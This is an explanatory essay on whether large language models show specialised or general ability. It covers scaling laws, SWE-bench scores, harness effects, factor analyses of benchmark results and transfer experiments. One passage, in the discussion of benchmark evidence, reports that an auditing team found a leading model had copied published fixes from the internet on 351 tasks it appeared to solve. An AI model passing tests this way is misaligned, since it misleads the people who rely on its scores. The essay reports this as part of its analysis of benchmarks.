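# Specialised and emergent capability in large language models, and what each suggests about the future of AI

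## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by running the program on a huge body of writing and correcting its predictions. Further training turns the predictor into something that answers questions, writes software and, with suitable code around it, works through long tasks without supervision. Its ability is broad but uneven. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to apply it, in ways no person who knew the definition would.

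People arguing about where AI is going often describe this ability as specialised or emergent. A system has specialised capability if it is strong in one field relative to its own strength elsewhere, or relative to rivals of similar overall strength. An ability is emergent, in the narrow sense, if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend of the small ones. Do present language models show specialised skill, emergent behaviour, or both, and does either help to predict what advanced AI will be like?

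An example makes the terms easier to distinguish. Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever someone enters 29 February, and a language model has to fix the bug, given a user's complaint and the program's source code.

### How developers make a language model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers assemble a corpus of web pages, books, papers and source code, often trillions of tokens long. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. During training, the model always continues from the true text, even where its own prediction was wrong. In use, it has to continue from its own output, so an early mistake stays in the text on which all later predictions depend.

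The training corpus contains public code, including a good deal that handles dates. To predict this code well, a model must have parameters that capture some regularities of calendars and programming languages, even though nobody teaches it about leap years directly.

Pretraining loss measures how well the prediction goes. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one hundredth adds 4.6. Lower is better. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture: a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Different models cut text into tokens differently,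 so researchers who compare them often convert the loss into bits per byte of text.

The loss falls with scale, and it falls smoothly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of data and in the amount of computation, provided the other two did not get in the way. For computation, spent in the best way, the law is

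L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C₀ is a constant. The exponent is small. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a fall of 11%, and a hundred times the computation brings a fall of about 21%.

That formula would carry the loss all the way to zero, which cannot be right, since no predictor could foresee every word that people write. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) therefore fitted a version with a floor:

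L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable in principle. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that enlarging only the model or only the data soon gains little, because a small model cannot represent what more data would add, and a large model with too little data has undertrained parameters.

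These laws are curves fitted to measurements, so they can fail outside the measured range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula with the floor to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. Still, "bigger is predictably better" is a fair summary of how the average loss has behaved over many orders of magnitude.

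A lower loss means that a model predicts text better overall, but it doesn't show whether the model has improved at a particular skill, such as repairing calendars. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance averaged over many domains also follows smooth curves, while single tasks may improve, level off or get worse. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. The other 28 showed noise, reversals, sudden jumps or no trend.

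The 39% depends partly on how the experiments were set up. One reading-comprehension task showed no trend in one family of models because their losses spanned too narrow a range, but a trend appeared in a family with a wider range. Pretraining data also matter. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites findings that loss corresponds to capability, even across model sizes and architectures, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. The smooth curve is real, but it is not enough on its own to predict when a particular skill will appear.

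After pretraining, the model simply continues text. Given the complaint about 29 February, it might well produce a second complaint, since on web forums one complaint often follows another. Post-training changes this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model trains to score well on those predictions.

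A third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits programming and mathematics because a computer can check the results. In a bug-fixing task, the model produces several candidate repairs. A checking program runs each one and awards +1 if it works and −1 if it does not, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more probable. Because no person has to judge the outputs, it is comparatively cheap to train a model in fields where answers can be checked, which is one reason to expect a model's abilities to be uneven across fields. Van Duijn and colleagues write that fine-tuning often lets a small model beat a larger one on the specific task it was tuned for.

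### Benchmarks, harnesses and agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard design for bug fixing. It contains 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects, each with the repair that the project's programmers adopted. The model receives a written report of the problem, 195 words long on average, and the whole codebase, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, which is a list of lines to change. At least one test must fail before the patch and pass after it, and a median of 51 further tests check that the patch broke nothing else.

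In 2023 the best model on this benchmark, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems. The set-up strongly affected this score. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model used them to write its patch. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search found none of the needed files in almost half of the cases. When given the right files instead, the same model resolved 4.8% of the problems.

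Developers now rarely leave a model this limited. They add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model and harness together are called an agent. For the calendar bug, the harness might start by putting the complaint and a list of permitted commands in the model's input. The model outputs a command, such as a search for the function that reads dates. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the input. The model then requests a file and proposes an edit, and the harness runs the tests. If the test for 29 February still fails, the harness adds the error message to the input and the loop continues until the model reports that the work is finished or the budget runs out.

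Scores have risen greatly since 2023. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) released a repaired benchmark on which Claude Opus 5, running in the Claude Code harness, resolved 638 of 642 tasks (99.4%). The tasks differ from those of 2023, and some of the instructions are clearer, so the difference between the two scores means little. But the best systems now repair faults in large, unfamiliar codebases almost every time when the instructions are clear and tests exist.

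### Model, system and product

Claude Opus 5 scored that 99.4% at a particular effort setting in a particular harness, and Dan and colleagues deliberately report their results this way. Much of the public discussion credits the model alone. *Position* (2026) objects that such a result is a property of the harness and environment as a whole, with the model as one component. For example, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on the earlier SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

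How much of such a gap comes from the harness is less certain than it looks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed, which earlier comparisons had not done. No harness led consistently. At the median, changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of the hardest tasks, and so did repeating the run unchanged. Some pairings of model and harness did show large effects, but not in a consistent direction. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. These results suggest that a harness affects how much of its ability a given model can use, and seldom adds a fixed amount. Sometimes a model with a harness can do what the model alone could not. Van Duijn and colleagues mention the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which explicit reasoning and checking steps turned failed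 coordination into reasonable play.

A product is distinct from the model it runs on. Companies sell coding agents as a model plus a harness, under one name and at one price, and a company can put the same model behind a programming assistant, a customer-service bot with a house style and a general chat window. It may sell narrow products because buyers like tools made for their trade, or because a narrow tool is easier to price and to take responsibility for. Many narrow products can therefore run on a single broad model. It is also possible for a single chat window to run on a dozen narrow models, with a program that sends each question to one of them. Anyone who argues from what companies sell to what models can do needs a further premise, and often leaves it out.

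### Two pictures of advanced AI

In one view, advanced AI is a large collection of systems that each do limited tasks. One service might take a bug report and the code, use a set amount of computation, return a patch and stop. Others translate contracts, read scans or plan deliveries, and progress means adding services and improving existing ones. Eric Drexler's AI services model is the best-known version of this view. Under a definition on the forum LessWrong, such a service delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time, unlike an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

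In the other picture, general ability arises without anyone building it field by field. It might come from scale, if a large enough model, trained on enough text, can repair the calendar using the same underlying competence it uses for contracts and scans. Or it might come from integration, if models, tools and memory work together so closely that they can do tasks no single part could. Either way, the end point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can. In the variant called patchwork AGI, general capability first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

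The pictures overlap. A collection of narrow services might do anything a general system could if it covered enough tasks and passed work among the services well, and Drexler's report is subtitled *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. Someone who expects specialised parts and someone who expects a general whole may be describing the same system at different levels. They still disagree if one of them thinks that single models will be general, or that generality will appear where nobody designed it.

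### What evidence could decide between them

Both pictures predict systems that can repair calendars, but they differ in what else they predict. If a developer trains a model intensively on bug fixing alone and its results in chemistry and tax law also improve, the training has strengthened something the fields share. If those results stay the same or decline, the skill is specific to bug fixing. Scores on many different tests that rise and fall together from model to model would also suggest a common ability, although developers who improve everything at once could produce the same pattern. To test the effect of scale, one could train models of several sizes on the same data and see which skills appear without special preparation. To test the effect of integration, one could compare a combined system with its best single part, at equal cost, on work that nobody had divided up for it in advance.

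Unfamiliar tasks may be the most revealing case. If someone has to build and train a new component for each one, the world looks like the first picture, however many components there are.

A high score on one test doesn't show which picture is right, because a system drilled on bug fixing and a broadly capable one can both reach 99%. The score may also misstate how well a system fixes bugs. During their audit, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published repairs from the internet on 351 tasks it appeared to have solved. When they blocked access, it still solved only 237 of them. Blocking access also doesn't stop a model from using repairs it memorised during training. Low scores had been misleading as well. Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove 480 of the benchmark's original 731 tasks, many of which had rejected correct answers. Of 18 tasks that every system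 had failed, all the leading systems solved 15 once the instructions included what the tests required.

Even a valid score covers only a small part of the field. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists offshoots of SWE-bench for Java and other languages, for faults that show up in images, and for adding new features, and success on one does not guarantee success on the rest. Totals can also conceal differences within a single benchmark. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on 591 of the 642 repaired tasks, but on the 51 hardest Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30. Models with similar totals can also solve different problems. In the 2023 results, Jimenez and colleagues included SWE-Llama, which they had fine-tuned specifically for editing codebases. Given the right files, it solved 91 problems and Claude 2 solved 110, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the problems that SWE-Llama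 had solved.

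## Whether one general ability explains how models score on different tests

Claude 2 and SWE-Llama reached fairly similar totals on SWE-bench while often solving different problems. Across many benchmarks, though, a model that does well on one test usually does well on the rest, including tests that seem to have little in common with it. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on quite different mental tests, and he proposed that a single general ability, g, explained it. Several groups have now applied the methods that grew out of his work to language models.

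If one dimension accounts for nearly all the variation in scores among models, it is hard to describe the models as bundles of separate skills. If several dimensions are needed, that gives some support to the view of advanced AI as a collection of specialised systems.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Any two columns have a correlation between −1 and 1. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Five tests give ten correlations, one for each pair of tests.

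Principal component analysis summarises these correlations. It first rescales each test's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. It then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components. The five eigenvalues add up to 5, the total variance of the rescaled scores.

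If the five tests were uncorrelated, each eigenvalue would be 1, and the first component would account for 20% of the variance. If they were perfectly correlated, the first eigenvalue would be 5 and the others 0. Between these extremes, if every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (K − 1)r.

Factor analysis splits each test's variance into a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test, then finds dimensions, called factors, that explain the shared part. When the factors are uncorrelated, a test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the squared loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. A general factor is a single factor that explains most of the shared variance.

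*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyses the scores of 19 models on five tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The first component accounts for 4.50/5, or 90%, of the variance, the same share as if every pair of tests correlated at 0.875. Its weights on the five tests range from 0.44 to 0.46, so a model's score on this component is close to a plain average of its five results.

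A second measure, the effective number of dimensions, takes all the eigenvalues into account:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The value of d would be 1 if one component accounted for all the variance in scores, and 5 if all five components accounted for equal shares. The eigenvalues add up to 5, apart from rounding, and their squares add up to 20.39, so d = 25/20.39 = 1.23. By this measure, scores on the five tests vary along little more than one dimension, even though the tests appear to measure different things.

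With only 19 models, some of this could be luck. The usual check is to shuffle each column separately, which destroys any link between the tests, and see how large the eigenvalues are by chance. Krakauer did this 10,000 times. The real first eigenvalue was 4.50, while the shuffled tables gave a value below 2.06 in 95% of cases. The real second eigenvalue was 0.35, far below its threshold of 1.48.

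### How strong the general factor is

Larger samples give a general factor too, though usually a weaker one. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of arithmetic, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Among people, mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

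Taken at face value, that would make ability more general in language models than in people, but similarity among the tests may have inflated the figure, as Ilić and Gignac accept. Nine of the 12 tests were sections of one exam, MMLU, and none involved spatial problems. The three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so including all three was close to counting the same test three times. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four distinct abilities beneath the general one, but that statistical model produced impossible values (negative variances), so they settled on a general factor plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They decline to call the general factor intelligence, because it may reflect what language models have learned rather than how well they deal with new problems.

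Newer data partly address the concern that the tests are too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks covering science, programming, mathematics, long documents, following instructions and multi-step work with tools. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance overall. Its share was 89% for GPQA Diamond and, at the low end, 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. These benchmarks are different enough that overlap in content is unlikely to explain the whole result.

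Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared benchmarks by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models' scores. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

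This agreement is the rationale for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It chooses these values so that the curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

fits the known results as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale, provided other models link the tests they did take.

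*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of the data behind this same index, gives the lowest estimate, with the first principal component capturing about half of the variance. Its benchmarks are more varied than the tests in the other studies, and include video questions, computer games and operating a desktop. The table of scores also had many gaps, which Epoch filled with estimates based on similar models. The first component's share depends on which tests and models are included, so 50%, 66%, 75% and 90% are not measurements of the same quantity.

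A general factor can also appear because the sample mixes very unequal models. Larger models do better at most things, and so do newer ones. A table that includes both GPT-2 and a model from 2025 will show high correlations between almost any two tests.

Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tries to measure how much model size contributes to the correlations between tasks. Across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, the mean correlation was 0.64. Kearns estimated how the score on each task rises with the number of parameters, subtracted that estimate, and correlated what was left. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is a proxy for size. The figures support a weaker claim, since three quarters of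 the mean correlation remained after the correction. Some of that remaining correlation may still come from scale, because models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of data.

Release date has a comparable effect. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line trend over time accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of the five tests. With that trend removed, all ten correlations stay positive, but their mean falls from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%. Models that beat the trend on one test still tend to beat it on the others. Progress over time therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor, but the unadjusted figures overstate how strongly scores on different tests correlate among comparable models.

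### What the first factor leaves out

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model takes many steps, such as doing office work, operating a computer or running a factory in a video game. It gives negative weight to two vision tests and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern from the weights and said, "it's Claude". The component is called "Claudiness" for this reason, and its five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

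Because the components are uncorrelated by construction, this result means that Claude models were weaker at mathematics, and stronger at agentic tasks, than other models of the same general level. It does not mean they were poor at mathematics outright. The pattern matches Anthropic's main focus at the time, which was agentic programming. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and a new analysis might well find that the second component reflects something else.

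Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, report far more structure. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, with names such as long-document comprehension, specialist question answering and graduate-level reasoning. The result was fairly stable, since all eight factors reappeared in nearly the same form when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models.

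Some of the difference between the eight factors found in 60 models and the single factor found in 156 is due to the tasks, which include bias probes, summarisation and dialogue, but more is due to method. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1, a rule that Krakauer warns keeps too many in small samples. They also treat the eight skills as uncorrelated. Factor analysis lets the analyst rotate the axes, which means describing the same space from a different angle, and analysts usually choose an angle at which each test loads heavily on only a few factors. This rotation spreads a general factor across all the new axes. The same table can therefore give a large general factor under one description and several separate skills under another, and both fit the data equally well.

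The eight-factor description is more useful for choosing between models of similar strength. Maimon and colleagues compare two models rated 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. Despite their similar ratings, the models had clearly different strengths across the eight skills. The general factor mostly separates strong models from weak ones, so much of the remaining difference between similarly strong models is in the smaller factors.

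### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor has already peaked. He divides the models into four periods and analyses each separately, using all of the five tests above except GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
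| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all trained larger models on more text, which improved every ability together, and that their approaches then began to diverge. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which write out long working before they answer. These did especially well at hard mathematics and science. If he is right, models are becoming more specialised as AI advances, which would favour the picture of many specialised systems.

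The drop to 64% is weak evidence because it rests on four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a significance test. In his shuffling results for the other periods, unrelated scores from seven models on four tests produce a first eigenvalue above 2.56, or 64% of the total, in one table out of twenty. With four models, this happens by chance even more often. A share of 64% in the last period is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none.

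The falling correlations also have a duller explanation. Suppose that two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with some independent error. Their correlation is

r = s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the spread of ability among the models and e is the spread of the errors. If models differ by about 10 points and the errors are about 3 points, the correlation is 0.92. If a later group of models differs by only 3 points, it drops to 0.50, even though both tests still measure the same single ability. The correlations in the table fall by a similar amount, from 0.90 to 0.43. By late 2024 the leading models had similar scores on these tests, and some of the tests were close to their ceilings, so a fall of this kind was to be expected.

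A better-supported comparison uses all five tests and seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, and the component passed the shuffling test in both periods. Krakauer rightly says that a general upward trend cannot explain this fall, since each period is short. A narrower spread of ability could still explain it, because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ.

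When Krakauer adds models one at a time in order of release, instead of splitting them into periods, the first component's share of the variance on the four tests stays above 90%. It peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. He argues, fairly, that the weak early models dominate these cumulative figures and hide the change. But the two methods give different results on whether the share fell substantially, and 22 models are too few to tell which is right.

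The paper's estimates of dimension also disagree with one another. Krakauer writes that the effective number of dimensions, d, rose from 1.3 to 1.9 on the five-test battery as reasoning models arrived. Elsewhere he gives 1.23 for all the models together, which matches the calculation above. The figures 1.9 and 1.23 cannot both describe the same 19 models. If the first component holds 90% of the variance, d can be at most 1.23, however the rest is divided, and a d of 1.9 would require the first component to hold 73% or less. The higher figure may come from an earlier, smaller version of the data.

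Finally, Krakauer argues that, apart from the general factor, strength in one area comes at the expense of another. When he subtracts the first component from the scores and correlates what remains, seven of the ten correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24.

Subtracting the first component produces most of this negative correlation. The component is nearly a plain average of the five scores, so removing it leaves each model with five numbers that add up to about zero. If one is above zero, the others must on balance be below it. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4, so an average of −0.24 is about what would appear if there were no trade-offs.

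The individual correlations are more informative, because some are far from −0.25. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at +0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond was also strongly negative in both middle periods. This pattern suggests a modest but real difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. It does not show that improving at one makes a model worse at the other, because GSM8K and GPQA Diamond still correlated at +0.47 when Krakauer removed the time trend instead of the general factor. Models that were good at science for their date were usually good at school arithmetic too.

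### One deep ability, or many that developers pay for separately

Even a very strong general factor could have different causes, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them at once. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are independent and developers have to work on each separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

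Test scores alone cannot distinguish a general ability from the effect of a developer's budget. Suppose arithmetic, programming and translation have nothing in common, and every developer divides its budget equally among them. Developers with larger budgets get higher scores on all three tests. The scores correlate perfectly and the first component accounts for 100% of the variance, although the three skills share only the budget. A single ability underlying all three would produce the same pattern.

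Psychologists have had this argument about people for more than a century. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that scores on different tests can easily correlate without a general ability behind them, if each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small processes. Krakauer separates the correlation, which is well established in people, from the claim that a single ability causes it. The contingent explanation is stronger for AI than for people, because developers design models to do well on published tests.

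Both possibilities have precedents. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. A few years later, models that had only learned to predict text overtook specialised programs on a wide range of language tasks, which looked much more like one deep ability. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and exceptional results in advanced mathematics did not follow. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries, though such training might still carry over to other fields.

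Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that no developer has worked on, to see whether the results follow the general factor. It sees two obstacles. People outside the companies do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Tests on which leading models do badly also attract the most attention, which biases the selection of tests.

Haznitrama and colleagues come close to such an experiment. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine brain function, and gave them to ten models from 2025. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker completes a grid of patterns. In a search task, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens without going back to boxes already ruled out. In a card-sorting task, the sorting rule changes without warning. Models' average scores across the three tests correlated strongly with their general capability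 (0.86), but their scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with it (0.09). Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the weaker models on the hard version of the search task, had the best score on the picture puzzles, at 49%, while GPT-5 scored 28%. These figures are rough because only ten models were tested. They suggest that general capability extends to some unfamiliar tests but not to others, so neither explanation is fully right.

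Whether models have one general ability or many separate ones has less effect on how broad future systems will be than on how much data, computation and money that breadth will require. Developers who must build each ability separately can still make a system that does nearly everything, as long as they have the resources to keep adding fields. If one ability governs the rest, much of that breadth comes without separate work on each field, and it extends to tasks nobody prepared for.

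### Comparing models with people

All these analyses compare models with one another, so they cannot detect a weakness that every model shares equally. If every model failed a test of reading clocks, the scores would not vary, and no factor would reflect the weakness. Models can therefore share a strong general factor and still do better than experts at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others. Many writers call such uneven profiles "jagged".

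The psychological tests show how uneven performance can be. On the hard version of the search task, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.98 out of 1 when the boxes were identified in text and 0.005 when they were shown only in a picture. The format made no significant difference for the 11 people who took the test. On Raven's matrices, people averaged 81% with pictures but about 44% with a version made of letters and symbols. GPT-5 outscored them on the symbolic version, with 54% or 61% depending on the answer format. People made mistakes on the search task because they had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, while the models had the full record and still failed to use it correctly.

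A single scale cannot represent some differences between people and models. Most people do nearly perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the reverse. A one-number index has to rank one above the other on both tests. A four-axis version of the Epoch index, which appeared in September 2026, avoids this problem by rating every test-taker on four abilities and letting each benchmark draw on them in different proportions. It includes nine levels of human performance alongside the models, from an average person to a committee of experts. The four axes also predicted held-back scores much better than a single axis did.

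The axes are named after the tests that define them most clearly. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models score above every human level, although these tests mainly reward broad recall. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scores 95% and experts in the field score 81%. On agentic capabilities, the best models had just about reached the level of a skilled generalist. On fluid intelligence, which here means solving abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person and below experts. The fourth axis consists of older question-answering tests that nobody has run on recent models, so the apparent human lead there is weak evidence that people still do better.

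These positions are less certain than they would look on a chart. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, about six for each test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes, so the builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, mostly on the agentic axis. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The evidence that people and models have different patterns of strengths and weaknesses is therefore good, but exactly where the line between them falls depends heavily on the assumptions.

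Individual gaps can also close quickly. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player, who must discover the rules and the goal, into small interactive environments with no instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best leading model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. The 62.7% score comes from the Foundation's standard harness, which it uses for like-for-like comparison. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that had features designed by OpenAI.

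Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose enough within six months of March to show that the test was not a lasting limit of language models. But the rise does not show which of Epoch's explanations is right. Better general ability might have helped models in unfamiliar environments, or developers might have seen the test, built many practice environments like it and trained models on them. Keeping the test environments private stops models from memorising them, but developers can still train models on similar ones.

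There is some evidence that stronger models not only make fewer errors but also find more of the same things hard as people do. Haznitrama and colleagues checked whether the conditions that were hard for people were also hard for each model. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the agreement was about as high as between one person and another. For the other eight models, it was near zero or negative. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and researchers keep designing tests around whatever current models cannot do, so people will nearly always be ahead on some benchmark. Giving a fixed and varied set of tests to successive models and to the same groups of people would provide a firmer answer. The table behind the four-axis index is still far from that, with 94% of its cells empty.

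## Whether skill in one field comes from training in that field

Training experiments can provide some of the evidence that test scores lack, because they measure transfer, which is improvement on a task the model wasn't trained on, caused by training on another task.

### A measure of transfer

The simplest measure is a ratio:

transfer = gain on the untrained task / gain on the trained task.

In an invented example, training on bug fixing raises a model's bug-fixing score from 40% to 60% and its chemistry score from 50% to 55%. The ratio of the chemistry gain to the bug-fixing gain is 5/20, or 0.25. If the training had instead lowered the chemistry score to 46%, the ratio would be −0.2.

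The ratio becomes unreliable when the gains are small or the starting scores very low. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version based on relative gains, which measure each improvement as a percentage of the starting score. For one model trained only on mathematics, the index for other kinds of reasoning was 741.5%, as if the untrained tests had gained seven times as much as the trained ones. Nearly all of that came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. The model improved on one of the other three tests in the group and got worse on two, and those three alone would have given a negative index. It is safer to report the gain on each test in percentage points.

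"Untrained" also refers only to the stage of training under study. Pretraining has already exposed the model to chemistry, law and most other subjects, so a positive ratio may mean that the new training brought out skill the model already had.

### Experiments that train on one field

Huan and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model fresh from pretraining, and trained it on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated full worked solutions by a larger model. In the second, reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The average scores, in per cent, were:

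| Tests | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (conversation, following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper gives the average score for reinforcement learning on other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0. With 51.0, the transfer ratio for reinforcement learning is about 0.8 for other reasoning and 0.3 for the last group. The planning test again accounts for much of the 0.8, and without it the ratio falls below 0.4. Even so, reinforcement learning improved scores on all eight tests outside mathematics, while imitation cut the last group's average by more than half.

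Some of that drop probably comes from the form of the answers. One of the tests asks for a yes-or-no judgement on whether a text contains invented facts, and the imitating model scored 2.3%, far worse than guessing. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to how much each disturbs the model. Reinforcement learning did shift the model's output probabilities less. But on tasks needing little reasoning, their measure of change in the model's internal activity was almost the same for both methods (36.9 against 38.2), although the scores differed by 32 points.

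*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also reports an advantage for reinforcement learning over imitation, though between more closely related fields. The researchers trained a small model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on school arithmetic. It scored 83% before training, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning.

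The subject a model trains on may matter less than one would expect. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in separate runs of 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and reward. One run used competition mathematics with an automatic check of the answer. Another used ordinary conversation, scored by a separate model that predicts which replies people prefer. On a standard mathematics test, the score rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with mathematics training and to 79.2% with conversation training. On short programming tasks, which neither run had focused on, it rose from 58.5% to 82.9% and 82.3% respectively.

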